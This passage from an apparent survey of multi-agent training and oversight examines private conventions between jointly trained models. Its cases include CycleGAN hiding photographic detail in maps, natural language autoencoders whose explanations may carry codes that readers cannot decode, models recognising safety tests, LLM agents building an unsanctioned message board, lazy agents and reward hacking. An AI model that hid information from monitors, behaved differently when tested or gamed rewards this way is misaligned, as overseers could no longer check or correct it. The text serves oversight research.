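Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they were random, while expecting sensible moves from now on. In the card game Hanabi, for example, the agent takes a hint that a card is green to mean only that the card is green. Agents that used only this literal information scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, where agents from separate training runs play together. Repeating the training, with each new level interpreting past moves as if the level below had made them, raised the scores to 24.10 and 23.76 by the fourth level. Conventions therefore added about three points, and agents could gain those points with conventions that separate runs shared.

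Forkel and colleagues found a simpler remedy: reward agents for keeping their choices fairly random during training, then have them always take their preferred action afterwards. An agent cannot rely on a partner's accidental habit if the partner keeps departing from it. Raising the randomness setting from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score for pairs from 15.45 to 24.45, close to the self-play score of 24.48. For teams of four, cross-play rose from 0.31 to 24.10. They also prove that with enough randomness every run reaches the same strategy, although the proof covers only idealised agents that store a separate entry for every possible history.

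The remedy fails when a good strategy needs a reliable partner. If the penalty for showing the pet is 8 points instead of a few, showing it is worthwhile only if Bob then almost always guesses correctly. Agents trained with this much randomness give up on the game instead. In another cooperative game, Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the agents had become too random to learn much. Private conventions therefore depend partly on ordinary training settings, but no known setting removes them from every game without an unacceptable loss of performance.

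### Agents that understand each other but not people

A high cross-play score shows that separate runs have reached compatible conventions, but partners from outside those runs may still be unable to follow them. *Off-Belief Learning* paired agents with a bot trained to imitate human players. Other-play agents scored 21.77 with each other and 8.55 with the bot. Off-belief agents that used only literal information scored slightly lower with each other (20.85) but higher with the bot (13.56).

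One reason is that other-play removes only conventions that treat interchangeable things differently. An agent trained with it can still use every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", as one did. Separate other-play runs also tended to agree on using number hints to signal a playable card, though nobody had taught them to.

Hu and colleagues also tested their agents with people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with the self-play agent that had scored 20.99 in cross-play. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points earned before a team lost its last life. Teams with the self-play agent lost all their lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent evidently played much better with agents trained by the same method than with people.

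Cross-play is still useful as a quick first test. Wolski and colleagues asked whether it is too easy to pass when all the runs use the same code. They trained 22 versions of other-play agents for Yokai, varying details such as network type and learning schedule, and kept the 11 that played well enough. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with those from different versions, so changing the code made no measurable difference. To test whether people can work with an agent, researchers need people or a good substitute. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) supplies stand-ins for human Hanabi players, built from more than 100,000 human games.

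### A map that contained a photograph

In Hanabi, players expect hints to mean more than they literally convey. A message can also look complete and correct while carrying hidden information, which is called steganography. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports this in CycleGAN, a system that converts one kind of image into another.

In CycleGAN, one network learns to turn aerial photographs into street maps and a second learns to turn maps into photographs. Two other networks check that the outputs look like real maps and real photographs. Training also penalises any difference between a photograph and the version recovered after converting it to a map and back. This penalty is meant to make the map represent what is in the photograph.

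The recovered photographs were suspiciously close to perfect. One original photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The map showed the roof as plain grey, yet the second network put the dots back in the right places. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found faint, fine detail in areas that had looked blank. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map, too faint to notice, changed the recovered photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Compressing the map as a JPEG prevented recovery. Smoother noise, spread over neighbouring pixels, had little effect, so the second network was relying mainly on the fine detail rather than the visible map.

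A person checking the maps would have approved them, because they met every visible standard. The closed-interface condition failed even though only the map passed between the networks.

The training design gave the first network an incentive to hide information. A street map leaves out roof patterns and individual trees, so no ordinary map could earn a perfect score for recovering the photograph. The first network learned to hide the missing detail in the map, and training the two networks together made this more effective. As training went on, the researchers needed smaller and smaller changes to a map to make the second network produce a photograph of their choice. In effect, the second network was learning to respond to the hidden signal. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the first network a separate place to put the missing detail, so that it doesn't need to hide it.

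Freezing the receiver might slow this down but would not prevent it. The researchers could alter almost any map, too slightly to see, to make the trained second network produce a photograph of their choice. A sender in training could find such changes too, much as the MONA team's loan summarizer learned to sway a frozen model. Natural language autoencoders, an oversight tool made of two models trained together, raise the same concern about text.

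### Agents that already share a language

All these networks started without language, whereas language models start with English and have little need to invent a code. Recent experiments show that language models can also start communicating without being trained together. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a model the same eight hidden mathematical functions to predict. Each copy could test only eight inputs per function and was scored only on its own predictions. The instructions mentioned a shared message board but did not mention other agents or ask the copies to use the board.

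The five copies could pool their tests to get up to 40 results for each function instead of eight. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run, and Google's Argon 4 about 29. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Argon's average score rose from 0.629 without the board to 0.943 with it. Astra and another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, gained about 0.1. Three Anthropic models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, posted nothing. Some models also communicated when they had no board and only a note from a fictitious agent in a shared folder. The study followed the July 2026 incident in which isolated OpenAI agents built an unsanctioned message board.

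Here the agents opened a new channel just by interacting, with no joint reward and no training during the task. This is not evidence that they used a private code. Copies of one model already share a language, and plain requests for data would work well for them.

Developers may also replace the readable channel themselves. In latent communication, one model passes its internal numerical state directly to another instead of writing a message. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 such methods, which send the vectors that represent words, the output of an intermediate layer, or the stored results that a model uses to keep track of a text. These methods appeal to developers because they promise speed and detail. A single token can convey at most about 15 to 17 bits, while Liu puts the raw capacity of one internal state at over 40,000 bits. That comparison overstates the advantage of internal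 states, because a message can contain many tokens and a receiver may use only a small part of the state.

Liu reports that researchers in the field favour ordinary language for final answers and internal states for exchanges between agents. This is awkward for oversight by decomposition, because the overseer is supposed to check those exchanges. Some of the methods require no training, so the exchanges are unreadable by design and not because the agents adapted. The overseer then at least knows they are unreadable and can refuse to count them as checked.

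### Would English survive joint training?

Language drift is a gradual change in how a model uses human language when further training rewards success at a task rather than ordinary usage. None of the experiments above measures it in a team of language models, so the reasons to expect it there are inferred from smaller systems, and part of that inference is weak.

If the searcher and the summariser both start with the English code, they have a reason to keep it. If the searcher alone swaps "helped" and "harmed", the pair's score drops from 100% to 50%, and training pushes the searcher back. To avoid that drop, both would have to make the same swap at about the same time, and they would gain nothing by it. Networks that start from scratch have no such reason to stay with English. The 25% figure is therefore weak evidence about pretrained models, and the arbitrary choice of vocabulary in signalling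 games isn't enough reason to expect pretrained models to replace theirs.

However, English has many ways to express the same finding. If the searcher has two phrases for each finding, such as "no effect" and "no measurable effect", its choice between them can carry one extra bit while the overseer still reads every finding correctly. If the team gets more reward when the summariser knows which studies the checker tends to query, training can favour using that bit to convey this. The spare words in Kottur and colleagues' game and the faint detail in CycleGAN's maps suggest that joint training will use such spare capacity when doing so improves the training objective.

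In the MONA team's loan experiment, summaries carried hidden signals of nationality, which supports this for a model that began with English. But the same model wrote and read the summaries, so the experiment doesn't show how readily two separately trained models would develop such a signal.

Continuing to teach agents a language as they train may help them communicate with new partners and with people. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks to hunt prey on a grid while also teaching them to describe what they saw in a simple language, such as "Prey North". When the researchers mixed agents from different runs, teams that used this language lost a moderate amount of performance, while teams with invented codes lost clearly more. When people sent the agents a direction, the agents usually moved that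 way more often. A third kind of agent learned to send numerical messages close to a language model's representation of the right description, but it coped with new partners no better than agents with fully invented codes.

Toquebiau and colleagues taught the language throughout training, using examples that a program could generate because it had access to exactly what each agent saw. They did not test what would happen if the teaching stopped and only the joint reward remained. That would be closer to the case of a pretrained model, which learns English mostly before it is trained on tasks.

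Developers could test a language-model team with the methods from these games by replacing the summariser with one from another run, or with a frozen copy from before joint training, and seeing whether the score falls. A lower score would not be conclusive, because even Toquebiau and colleagues' agents that sent no messages did slightly worse with unfamiliar partners. A more specific test is to have another model reword each message without changing its meaning, much as JPEG compression changed the maps without visibly altering them. If the team does worse after a faithful rewording, the original wording probably carried extra information. This test would miss a signal in the searcher's choice of studies, because a faithful rewording would keep the same studies.

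## Natural language autoencoders, an oversight tool made of two models trained together

In a natural language autoencoder, one language model describes in English what is happening inside another model, and a partner model tries to recover the original from the description. Developers train the pair on how well the recovery works, and overseers read the descriptions. The pair could therefore develop a private convention within the text that overseers rely on, much as the image networks hid a photograph's details in a street map.

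### From numbers to English and back

A language model converts the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces a word. In the Anthropic paper *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with three copies of one model. The target model stays frozen and supplies activations, each from a single point in a text. The *verbaliser* receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs, called an explanation. The *reconstructor* reads only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation.

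If h is the activation, z the explanation and R(z) the reconstructor's output, training tries to minimise the average squared error

L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ].

The verbaliser learns by trial and error, earning more reward the closer R(z) comes to h. The reconstructor learns to predict h from the verbaliser's latest explanations. Both change at every training step, so each is always adapting to the other. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

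FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ],

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The tools that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the explanation to be readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start. Before the joint training, a Claude model summarised many snippets of text, and the verbaliser and reconstructor learned to translate between activations and those summaries. A penalty then discouraged the verbaliser from drifting too far. With both measures, the explanations stayed in English, although their writing quality declined steadily.

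### What overseers want from the text

An overseer who reads only a model's output misses whatever the model leaves out. For example, a model may infer a writer's native language from an English essay because this helps it predict the next word, but never mention the language in its output. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses such essays to test whether the autoencoders' explanations reveal what a model has inferred.

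The main worry in safety testing is that a model behaves well because it has recognised the test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations showed signs of such recognition in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, where Claude never mentioned it, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the prompts in eleven tests more realistic, the signs became less frequent or stayed level in every test, as they should if the tool measures something real.

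The tool also helped in an auditing game, in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Without access to the model's training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% with other tools. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. Putting the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model into words revealed the secret word in most cases.

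The explanations also contain many false details. In one example, the verbaliser's explanation for a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which show that 64% of claims about themes were plausible, but only 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring points in the text, and confirming findings by other methods. That works for generating hypotheses, but an overseer who uses an explanation as a check also needs accurate details, because a false account of what a model is doing may differ from the true one in a single detail.

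### Swapping the meanings of words

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a high reconstruction score can't show that the explanations are trustworthy.

Suppose the target model is the summariser from the iron report. The verbaliser writes that iron helped for one activation and that iron harmed for another. If the verbaliser swapped "helped" and "harmed" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading, the reconstructor would produce the same numbers, so the score would not change. But the doctor, who reads the explanations literally, would get the findings backwards.

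The general argument takes one line. Let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor, and σ any rule that replaces every possible text with another, without giving two texts the same replacement. The relabelled verbaliser is σ ∘ V (write the explanation, then apply σ), and the relabelled reconstructor is R ∘ σ⁻¹ (undo σ, then read). Together they give

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V.

Any score that depends only on the round trip from activation to activation is therefore the same for every σ, but an outside reader's success depends on σ. If σ is random, the reader does no better than with a text about something else. So even a perfect reconstruction score does not guarantee that a person can read the explanations. For the same reason, the joint reward in the four-word signalling game did not favour English.

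The proof concerns what can be learned from a score, and does not imply that training will scramble the words. Denamganaï notes that good reconstruction and readable text might still occur together in the tools that training actually produces. There is also a reason to expect a pair that starts in English to keep using it, as there was with the searcher and the summariser.

Zhang and Turner tested how far reconstruction keeps explanations truthful. They trained one tool normally on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and another with a warm start on deliberately false explanations. After joint training, the two reached almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68. But a Claude model judged 7.6% of the normal tool's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% for the other. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the corresponding conceptual point that a sentence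 can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

The false claims might form a private code, varying with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor learned to decode, but this result doesn't establish that. Even the false explanations usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a few true details like that may be enough for the reconstruction. Zhang and Turner found some support for this simpler reading. A tool whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each explanation, the part about the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

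### True accounts and near misses

Denamganaï then directly measured what a reader can learn from the explanations. The experiment used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, with the tool already released for each. The data were real chatbot conversations, 96 for Qwen and 93 for Gemma.

For each conversation, a separate model read the transcript and wrote short, accurate descriptions of its topic, the kind of exchange it was, what the user did and what the assistant did. The same model then wrote up to eight false versions of each description by changing one or two claims, such as replacing a "reality-shifting adventure" with a "time-traveling adventure". Denamganaï discarded false versions whose new words appeared in the transcript, and those that a judge reading the transcript did not consistently reject.

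A different AI model then acted as the overseer. It read the explanation of one activation from the end of the conversation and chose the account that the explanation supported. Its score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. But a reader might spot the true account without any evidence, perhaps because the edited sentences sound slightly odd. To measure this, Denamganaï ran the judge again with an explanation from a different conversation and called the result the floor. The *gain* is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

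gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

With Qwen's explanations, the judge scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, which is 12% of the possible improvement over the floor (0.052/0.437). In an easier version, the wrong answers were true accounts of other conversations, so the judge only had to recognise the right conversation.

| What the judge read | Gain when choosing the right conversation | Gain when choosing the true account | The same, with the true account reworded |
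|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript (Qwen's conversations) | 94.7% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Explanations of Qwen's activations | 73.3% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Explanations of Gemma's activations | 77% | 26% | 25% |

The explanations usually let the judge recognise the conversation, but gave it little help in rejecting a false account of that conversation.

The transcript was bound to do at least as well. If Y is a fact that the transcript T settles, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

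I(Y; z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T),

because the verbaliser sees only the activation, and the activation comes from the transcript. The informative result is the size of the gap. The transcript's near-perfect figure is partly built in, since a judge reading the same transcript had already filtered the rivals. However, a much smaller model, which only estimates whether one text implies another, still gained 63% from the transcript. The facts were therefore stated plainly enough for a simple reader to find.

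The tool would be more useful to an overseer where the transcript doesn't settle the question. Denamganaï tested one such case, asking whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the model without the hint showed whether it had. In the control prompts, the same hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. A simple classifier reading the activation just before the model answered could partly distinguish hint-driven answers from controls. On one set of questions, it ranked a hint-driven answer above a control 73% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Gemma. Yet none of the explanations at that point mentioned a hint, and no judge reading them gained more than 8%. The test covered only one point in the text, which Denamganaï chose because the classifier worked best there.

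### Replacing the partner

A private convention between the two models could explain these low gains. If the verbaliser had put the missing details into wording that only its partner understood, the partner should be able to recover them even though an outside judge would not.

Denamganaï tested this by using the reconstructor itself as the judge. It converts the explanation z and each candidate account c into activations, and prefers the account with the highest value of

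cos(R(c), R(z)),

which measures how closely the two activations point in the same direction. Denamganaï then replaced this reconstructor with the one from the other tool, which had never trained with the verbaliser. This is a form of cross-play, with the accounts and explanations held fixed.

With Qwen's explanations, the original partner gained 17.8% and the outsider 18.1%, so the pair showed no sign of sharing anything private. With Gemma's explanations, the original partner gained 12.2 percentage points more than the outsider (95% interval 4.5 to 19.9), so that pair apparently had conventions that the outsider missed. This advantage appeared only with the explanations' original wording. When Denamganaï reworded the correct explanations, Gemma's original partner did worse with the correct explanation than with a wrong one, for reasons that remain unclear.

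But judges built from the partner reconstructors failed too. Even with the original wording, none gained more than 28%, and after rewording none had a significant positive gain. A reader that shared all of the verbaliser's conventions still couldn't reliably pick the true account, so private conventions don't explain the main failure. The control is imperfect because the reconstructor learned to rebuild activations from full explanations, not to judge short accounts, and comparing directions may discard details that its output still contains.

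Denamganaï had expected that rewording the explanations would substantially damage reconstruction. But in 60 conversations with the Qwen tool, a typical rewording by an outside model moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% as far as substituting another conversation's explanation did. About one rewording in 20 moved it more than 25% as far, and a person could not have identified those rewordings from the text. Shuffling the words moved it 15% as far. Denamganaï takes this as a sign of conventions in word order, but the inference is weak because shuffling English also destroys much of its ordinary meaning.

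Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar tests on Claude. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. They still think enough further training would probably produce hidden codes.

### Where private codes did form

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) shows that this expectation is reasonable. Dingeto trained small pairs on activations from stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so that the true content was always known. In all five standard runs, the pair developed false claims that the reconstructor relied on. When Dingeto substituted an independent reconstructor, the share of these claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. The pairs developed these private codes even though they had started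 from correct descriptions.

Joint training wasn't sufficient to produce the codes either. When Dingeto first trained the target model to keep the relevant facts easy to read from its activations, the same joint training produced none. The pair stated those facts correctly, and an independent reconstructor could use them.

Dingeto found a different problem in the released Qwen tool. Replacing a specific claim with a false one affected reconstruction for only about 2% of claims, although the test probably misses some that matter. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it depended mainly on the gist. Simple classifiers were also about three times less accurate at recovering specific facts from the activations than at recovering the gist, so some of the missing details may never have reached the verbaliser. The hint experiment shows that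 other details can be present in the activation and still not reach the text.

Tools without a co-trained partner did no better than the autoencoder in Denamganaï's experiment. An Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions with known answers about activations, gave the judge a gain of 19% on Gemma, compared with 26% for the autoencoder. It might do better in its intended use, since Denamganaï gave it only a generic request, at a layer it had not trained on. A method that needs no training, which lists the words an activation makes most likely, gave a gain of at most 7%.

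Denamganaï's explanation is that the training objective rewards text for distinguishing one activation from another, but not for ruling out a false account of the same activation. This flaw in the designers' choice of reward would remain even if every word kept its ordinary meaning. Joint training may still have made the explanations less truthful. In Zhang and Turner's normal tool, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% after joint training, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw no such trend in theirs.

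This case qualifies the wider claim that components which learn together stop being separable, because it shows that developers could misdiagnose why such components fail. Private codes were possible in theory, appeared in toy models and left a trace in one of the two released tools, but the tools failed mainly because their explanations lacked necessary details. A developer who assumed a private code and forced the pair back into plain English would not have fixed that problem.

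Denamganaï proposes adding a reward for text that distinguishes true accounts from close alternatives, but has not tested it. Dingeto tried a related remedy, rewarding the verbaliser for claims that affected reconstruction. The reward rose because the verbaliser merged and rearranged its sentences, but the claims themselves did not improve on an independent check.

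## Language-model teams trained by reinforcement learning

Developers also train teams of language models on ordinary work, such as solving math problems or searching the web, and score each team on its final answer. Game-playing agents trained on a joint reward invented private codes, but the best-documented problem in language-model teams is a simpler one, in which a member stops doing the job its label describes.

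### One score for several agents

The developer gives each agent a role through its instructions, and the agents exchange messages until one of them gives a final answer. A program or a judge scores that answer. Many current methods have the team attempt the same question several times and compare the attempts. If Rᵢ is the score of attempt i, its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of all R) / (standard deviation of all R).

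Suppose a team makes four attempts, two right (score 1) and two wrong (score 0). The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right attempts have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes everything the agents wrote in the right attempts more likely and everything they wrote in the wrong ones less likely.

It is hard to work out which agent earned the score, a problem researchers call credit assignment. In one run of the iron report, the searcher might miss a large trial, but the summariser words its conclusion so cautiously that the doctor approves. Training then reinforces the careless search along with the careful summary. In another run, the search is complete but the summariser misreads a study, so training discourages a good search. These errors in assigning credit partly average out over many runs, but not when one agent reliably makes up for another's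 mistakes.

Finer-grained credit assignment is rare. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) sorts 84 papers and systems by what receives the credit, from a single token up to the whole team. Only two assign credit to individual messages, and only one of those estimates what would have happened without the message.

Developers must also decide whether the agents share weights. Each agent can be a separate model, or one model can play every role under different instructions. Sharing weights saves computing time, but training in one role can change behaviour in another.

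### A planner and a reasoner

In *ReMA*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained teams of two language models to solve mathematics problems. A planner (their "meta-thinking agent") reads the problem and writes a plan, and a reasoner carries it out. In the basic version, the planner writes one plan and the reasoner writes one solution. Both start as copies of the same model, and training alternates between them, updating one while keeping the other frozen.

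The reasoner earned 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format and −1 for any other wrong answer. The planner's reward was the share of the reasoner's attempts that were correct, minus 1 if the planner wrote an answer in the format reserved for final answers. Wan and colleagues added this penalty because the planner could otherwise earn its reward by solving the problem itself.

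With all three models tested, the trained team had a higher average score on seven mathematics benchmarks than a single agent trained by reinforcement learning. With Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, the team averaged 53.1% and the single agent 50.8%. Most of the team's improvement over the untrained model came from two small competition sets, where it solved four more problems out of 30 and four more out of 40. On four of the other five benchmarks, it did slightly worse than before training.

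A different reward changed who did what. Wan and colleagues rewarded the planner when the reasoner's attempts agreed with one another, whether or not they were right:

R = (number of attempts giving the most common answer) / (number of attempts).

The planner wrote out the solution in more detail and often included the final answer. The reasoner began checking the planner's work, and it used a stock phrase announcing such checks 30 times as often as under the original reward. Wan and colleagues call this a role reversal. The design makes it predictable, because giving the reasoner the answer is the easiest way to make its attempts agree. An overseer who mistook the first message for a plan and the second for an independent solution would count one answer twice.

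A planner can also stop contributing. In another experiment, the planner could break the problem into parts, reword it or pass it on without a plan. With a one-billion-parameter model, it soon settled on the last option, which avoided penalties for badly formatted plans, but it learned to choose according to the problem's difficulty when the model had eight billion parameters.

Wan and colleagues then let the agents talk for up to 30 turns and had them share weights, which sped up training. Accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55% to 70%. But under some settings for the number and length of turns, the agents repeated themselves at length or sent empty replies.

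### The lazy reasoner

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2025) reported that ReMA's reasoner tends to become a "lazy agent" that leaves its messages blank or merely repeats the planner.

In one of their examples, the two-member team had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner noticed the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner sent an empty reply. The planner then declared the work finished, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the answer without having examined the word. The correct number is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260.

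Zhang and colleagues measured laziness by testing how much each message affects the next one. They blocked the model's attention to one message and compared its predictions of the next message with its ordinary predictions. If the predictions barely change, the message has little influence. A copy of the planner's work scores low on this measure because the model can still see the original when the copy is hidden.

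The experiment compared three teams, each with a planner and a reasoner. In the untrained team, both agents had substantial influence. In the trained team, the reasoner had much less influence than the planner. In the third team, the trained agents received new instructions, which told the planner to leave the calculation to the reasoner and told the reasoner never to give trivial replies. This narrowed the gap, but the reasoner still had less influence than in the untrained team. During one training run, the reasoner's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero as the planner's grew.

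Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, was 75.0% for the untrained team, 74.4% for the trained one and 75.6% with the new instructions. These results differ by only three to six problems, so they are weak evidence about whether laziness reduces accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a detail of the training formula. To stop long conversations from dominating, ReMA divides the update for each turn by the number of turns in the run, T. Suppose two runs start the same way and earn the same reward, but one takes T_S turns and the other, longer one takes T_L. If Z is the size of a turn's update before the division, and g its size afterwards, then

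g_S / g_L = (T_L / T_S) × (Z_S / Z_L).

If two runs have equal Zs but one takes two turns and the other takes six, training pushes three times as hard towards the turn that led to the shorter run. Blank and copied replies tend to end a conversation sooner. In the first 20 training steps, runs with lazy behaviour did have fewer turns than the others.

This explanation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues say that the division also favours short runs when both runs fail, but their formula implies that it favours long ones, because the larger update pushes the model harder away from the short run. The division favours short runs only when they succeed, so it should encourage laziness only while lazy runs succeed fairly often. Zhang and colleagues also found that removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it.

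### Rewarding influence

The proposed fix, called Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds two rewards. One is for influence. For each message, it compares how probable the next message is with and without it:

log P(next message | full history) − log P(next message | history without this message).

It then averages this over messages from other runs that express nearly the same idea, so that the score depends less on wording. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, probably by mistake, since that order would penalise influential messages.) The other reward is for useful restarts. The reasoner can announce that it is discarding its earlier work, and it earns a reward if hiding that work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

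These are the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Untrained | Trained single agent | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.6% | 45.7% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 50.2% | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 55.4% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

With Dr. MAMR, both agents' influence grew during training. ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after 150 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model, while Dr. MAMR's training stayed stable. Removing any one of Dr. MAMR's three changes lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues tested this.

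The table contradicts Wan and colleagues, who found that ReMA did better than a trained single agent. The comparison may be unfair. Four of the seven scores behind ReMA's 52.0% are identical to Wan and colleagues' results for the basic version, which had separate weights and a single exchange. The lazy-agent study, however, describes ReMA as a team with shared weights and many turns, and it trained its own method on a different set of problems. The fall in the reasoner's influence is better supported than the claim that ReMA does worse than a trained single agent.

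When Zhang and colleagues had another model grade each turn separately, training collapsed within about 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking. Their printed formula adds the grade to a term that compares the new model's probabilities with the old one's, rather than to the reward, so this may have been a poor test of grading turns separately.

The lazy reasoner undermines the division of labour that an overseer's checks rely on. An overseer who checks plans for good strategy and solutions for correct arithmetic will find no arithmetic in the ELLIPSE solution, because the arithmetic is in the plan. Anyone who reads the whole conversation can see the dependency, but an overseer who trusts the labels or sees only one agent's messages will miss it.

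The influence measure could help such an overseer see whether each role still matters after training. It is less suitable as a reward for an agent that checks others. A checker that rightly approves good work changes little, so it may look lazy, and a reward for influence could teach it to raise needless objections. Influence also doesn't imply accuracy, since the planner's mistake about ELLIPSE was highly influential.

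### Kimi K2.5 trains only the orchestrator

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, in early 2026. K2.5 can act as an orchestrator that creates subagents as it needs them and runs them in parallel. According to Moonshot's launch page, it can use up to 100 subagents and make up to 1,500 tool calls, such as web searches.

According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot trains the orchestrator and keeps the subagents frozen. The subagents are copies saved earlier in the model's training, and the orchestrator's training treats their replies as information from the environment, like web search results. Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing them. Training the orchestrator and subagents together tends to be unstable, and the final score is a poor guide to how each subagent performed, because a correct answer "does not guarantee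 flawless subagent execution" and a wrong one does not mean that every subagent failed. To save computing time, Moonshot starts with small subagents and later switches to larger ones, so the subagents are frozen only within each stage.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf.

The first part rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because without it the orchestrator tends to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. The orchestrator can exploit this reward by launching many subagents without dividing the work usefully. The middle part, r_finish, counters this by rewarding subtasks that the subagents complete. But a subagent can complete a trivial subtask as easily as a useful one, so this part could be exploited too. The last part, r_perf, scores the final result. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂, the weights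 on the first two parts, to zero, which leaves only r_perf.

Moonshot also limits the time a run may take, using a measure called critical steps. If the orchestrator takes mₜ steps in stage t, and subagent i takes sₜ,ᵢ steps, then

critical steps = Σₜ (mₜ + maxᵢ sₜ,ᵢ).

The measure counts the orchestrator's steps and, in each stage, only the steps of the slowest subagent. Suppose a search needs 60 steps and the orchestrator uses one step to divide it among three subagents. The total is 21 if each subagent gets 20 steps, but 41 if they get 40, 10 and 10. The measure therefore rewards even splits, and launching more subagents lowers the total only if it shortens the longest branch.

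But extra subagents don't raise the total either. If the orchestrator adds ten that repeat the same searches in 20 steps each, the total is still 21, but an overseer has 13 reports to check instead of three. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which uses a similar measure, warns that redundant subagents can inflate the apparent speedup, so it interprets the speedup alongside answer quality and the total amount of text generated. Neither measure gives the orchestrator a reason to choose subtasks that are easy to check.

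On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% with subagents. Much of that gain may come from keeping each context short, because K2.5 working alone scored 74.9% when it discarded old material as its context filled up. On WideSearch, which asks for large tables of facts, subagents raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and made the work 3 to 4.5 times faster. These results compare K2.5 with and without subagents, so they don't show how frozen subagents compare with trained ones.

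### What freezing protects

Freezing the subagents while the orchestrator trains keeps their test results valid. A summariser that misreads one study in 50 will still misread them at that rate afterwards, provided it receives the same kind of instructions. The subagents also can't learn a private convention with the orchestrator, or learn to please whoever scores the final answer.

However, the orchestrator writes the instructions, and it is the component being trained. Like a model trained to write subquestions, an orchestrator rewarded for the doctor's approval could learn to ask only for favourable evidence. It might also learn to give the iron report to its checker one paragraph at a time, so that contradictory paragraphs never appear in the same context.

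Freezing therefore protects the four conditions unevenly:

- *Separate incentives* hold for the subagents, which earn no reward during this training. They fail for the orchestrator, whose reward depends on what it gets the subagents to do.
- *Local checkability* can fail if the orchestrator learns to divide the work in ways that hide faults between the parts.
- *Independent errors* get no help from freezing. Subagents copied from one checkpoint share its blind spots, and an orchestrator could learn which questions exploit them.
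- A *closed interface* depends on the software. Moonshot gives each subagent its own working memory and passes only selected results back, which closes some channels, but this would work equally well with subagents that learn.

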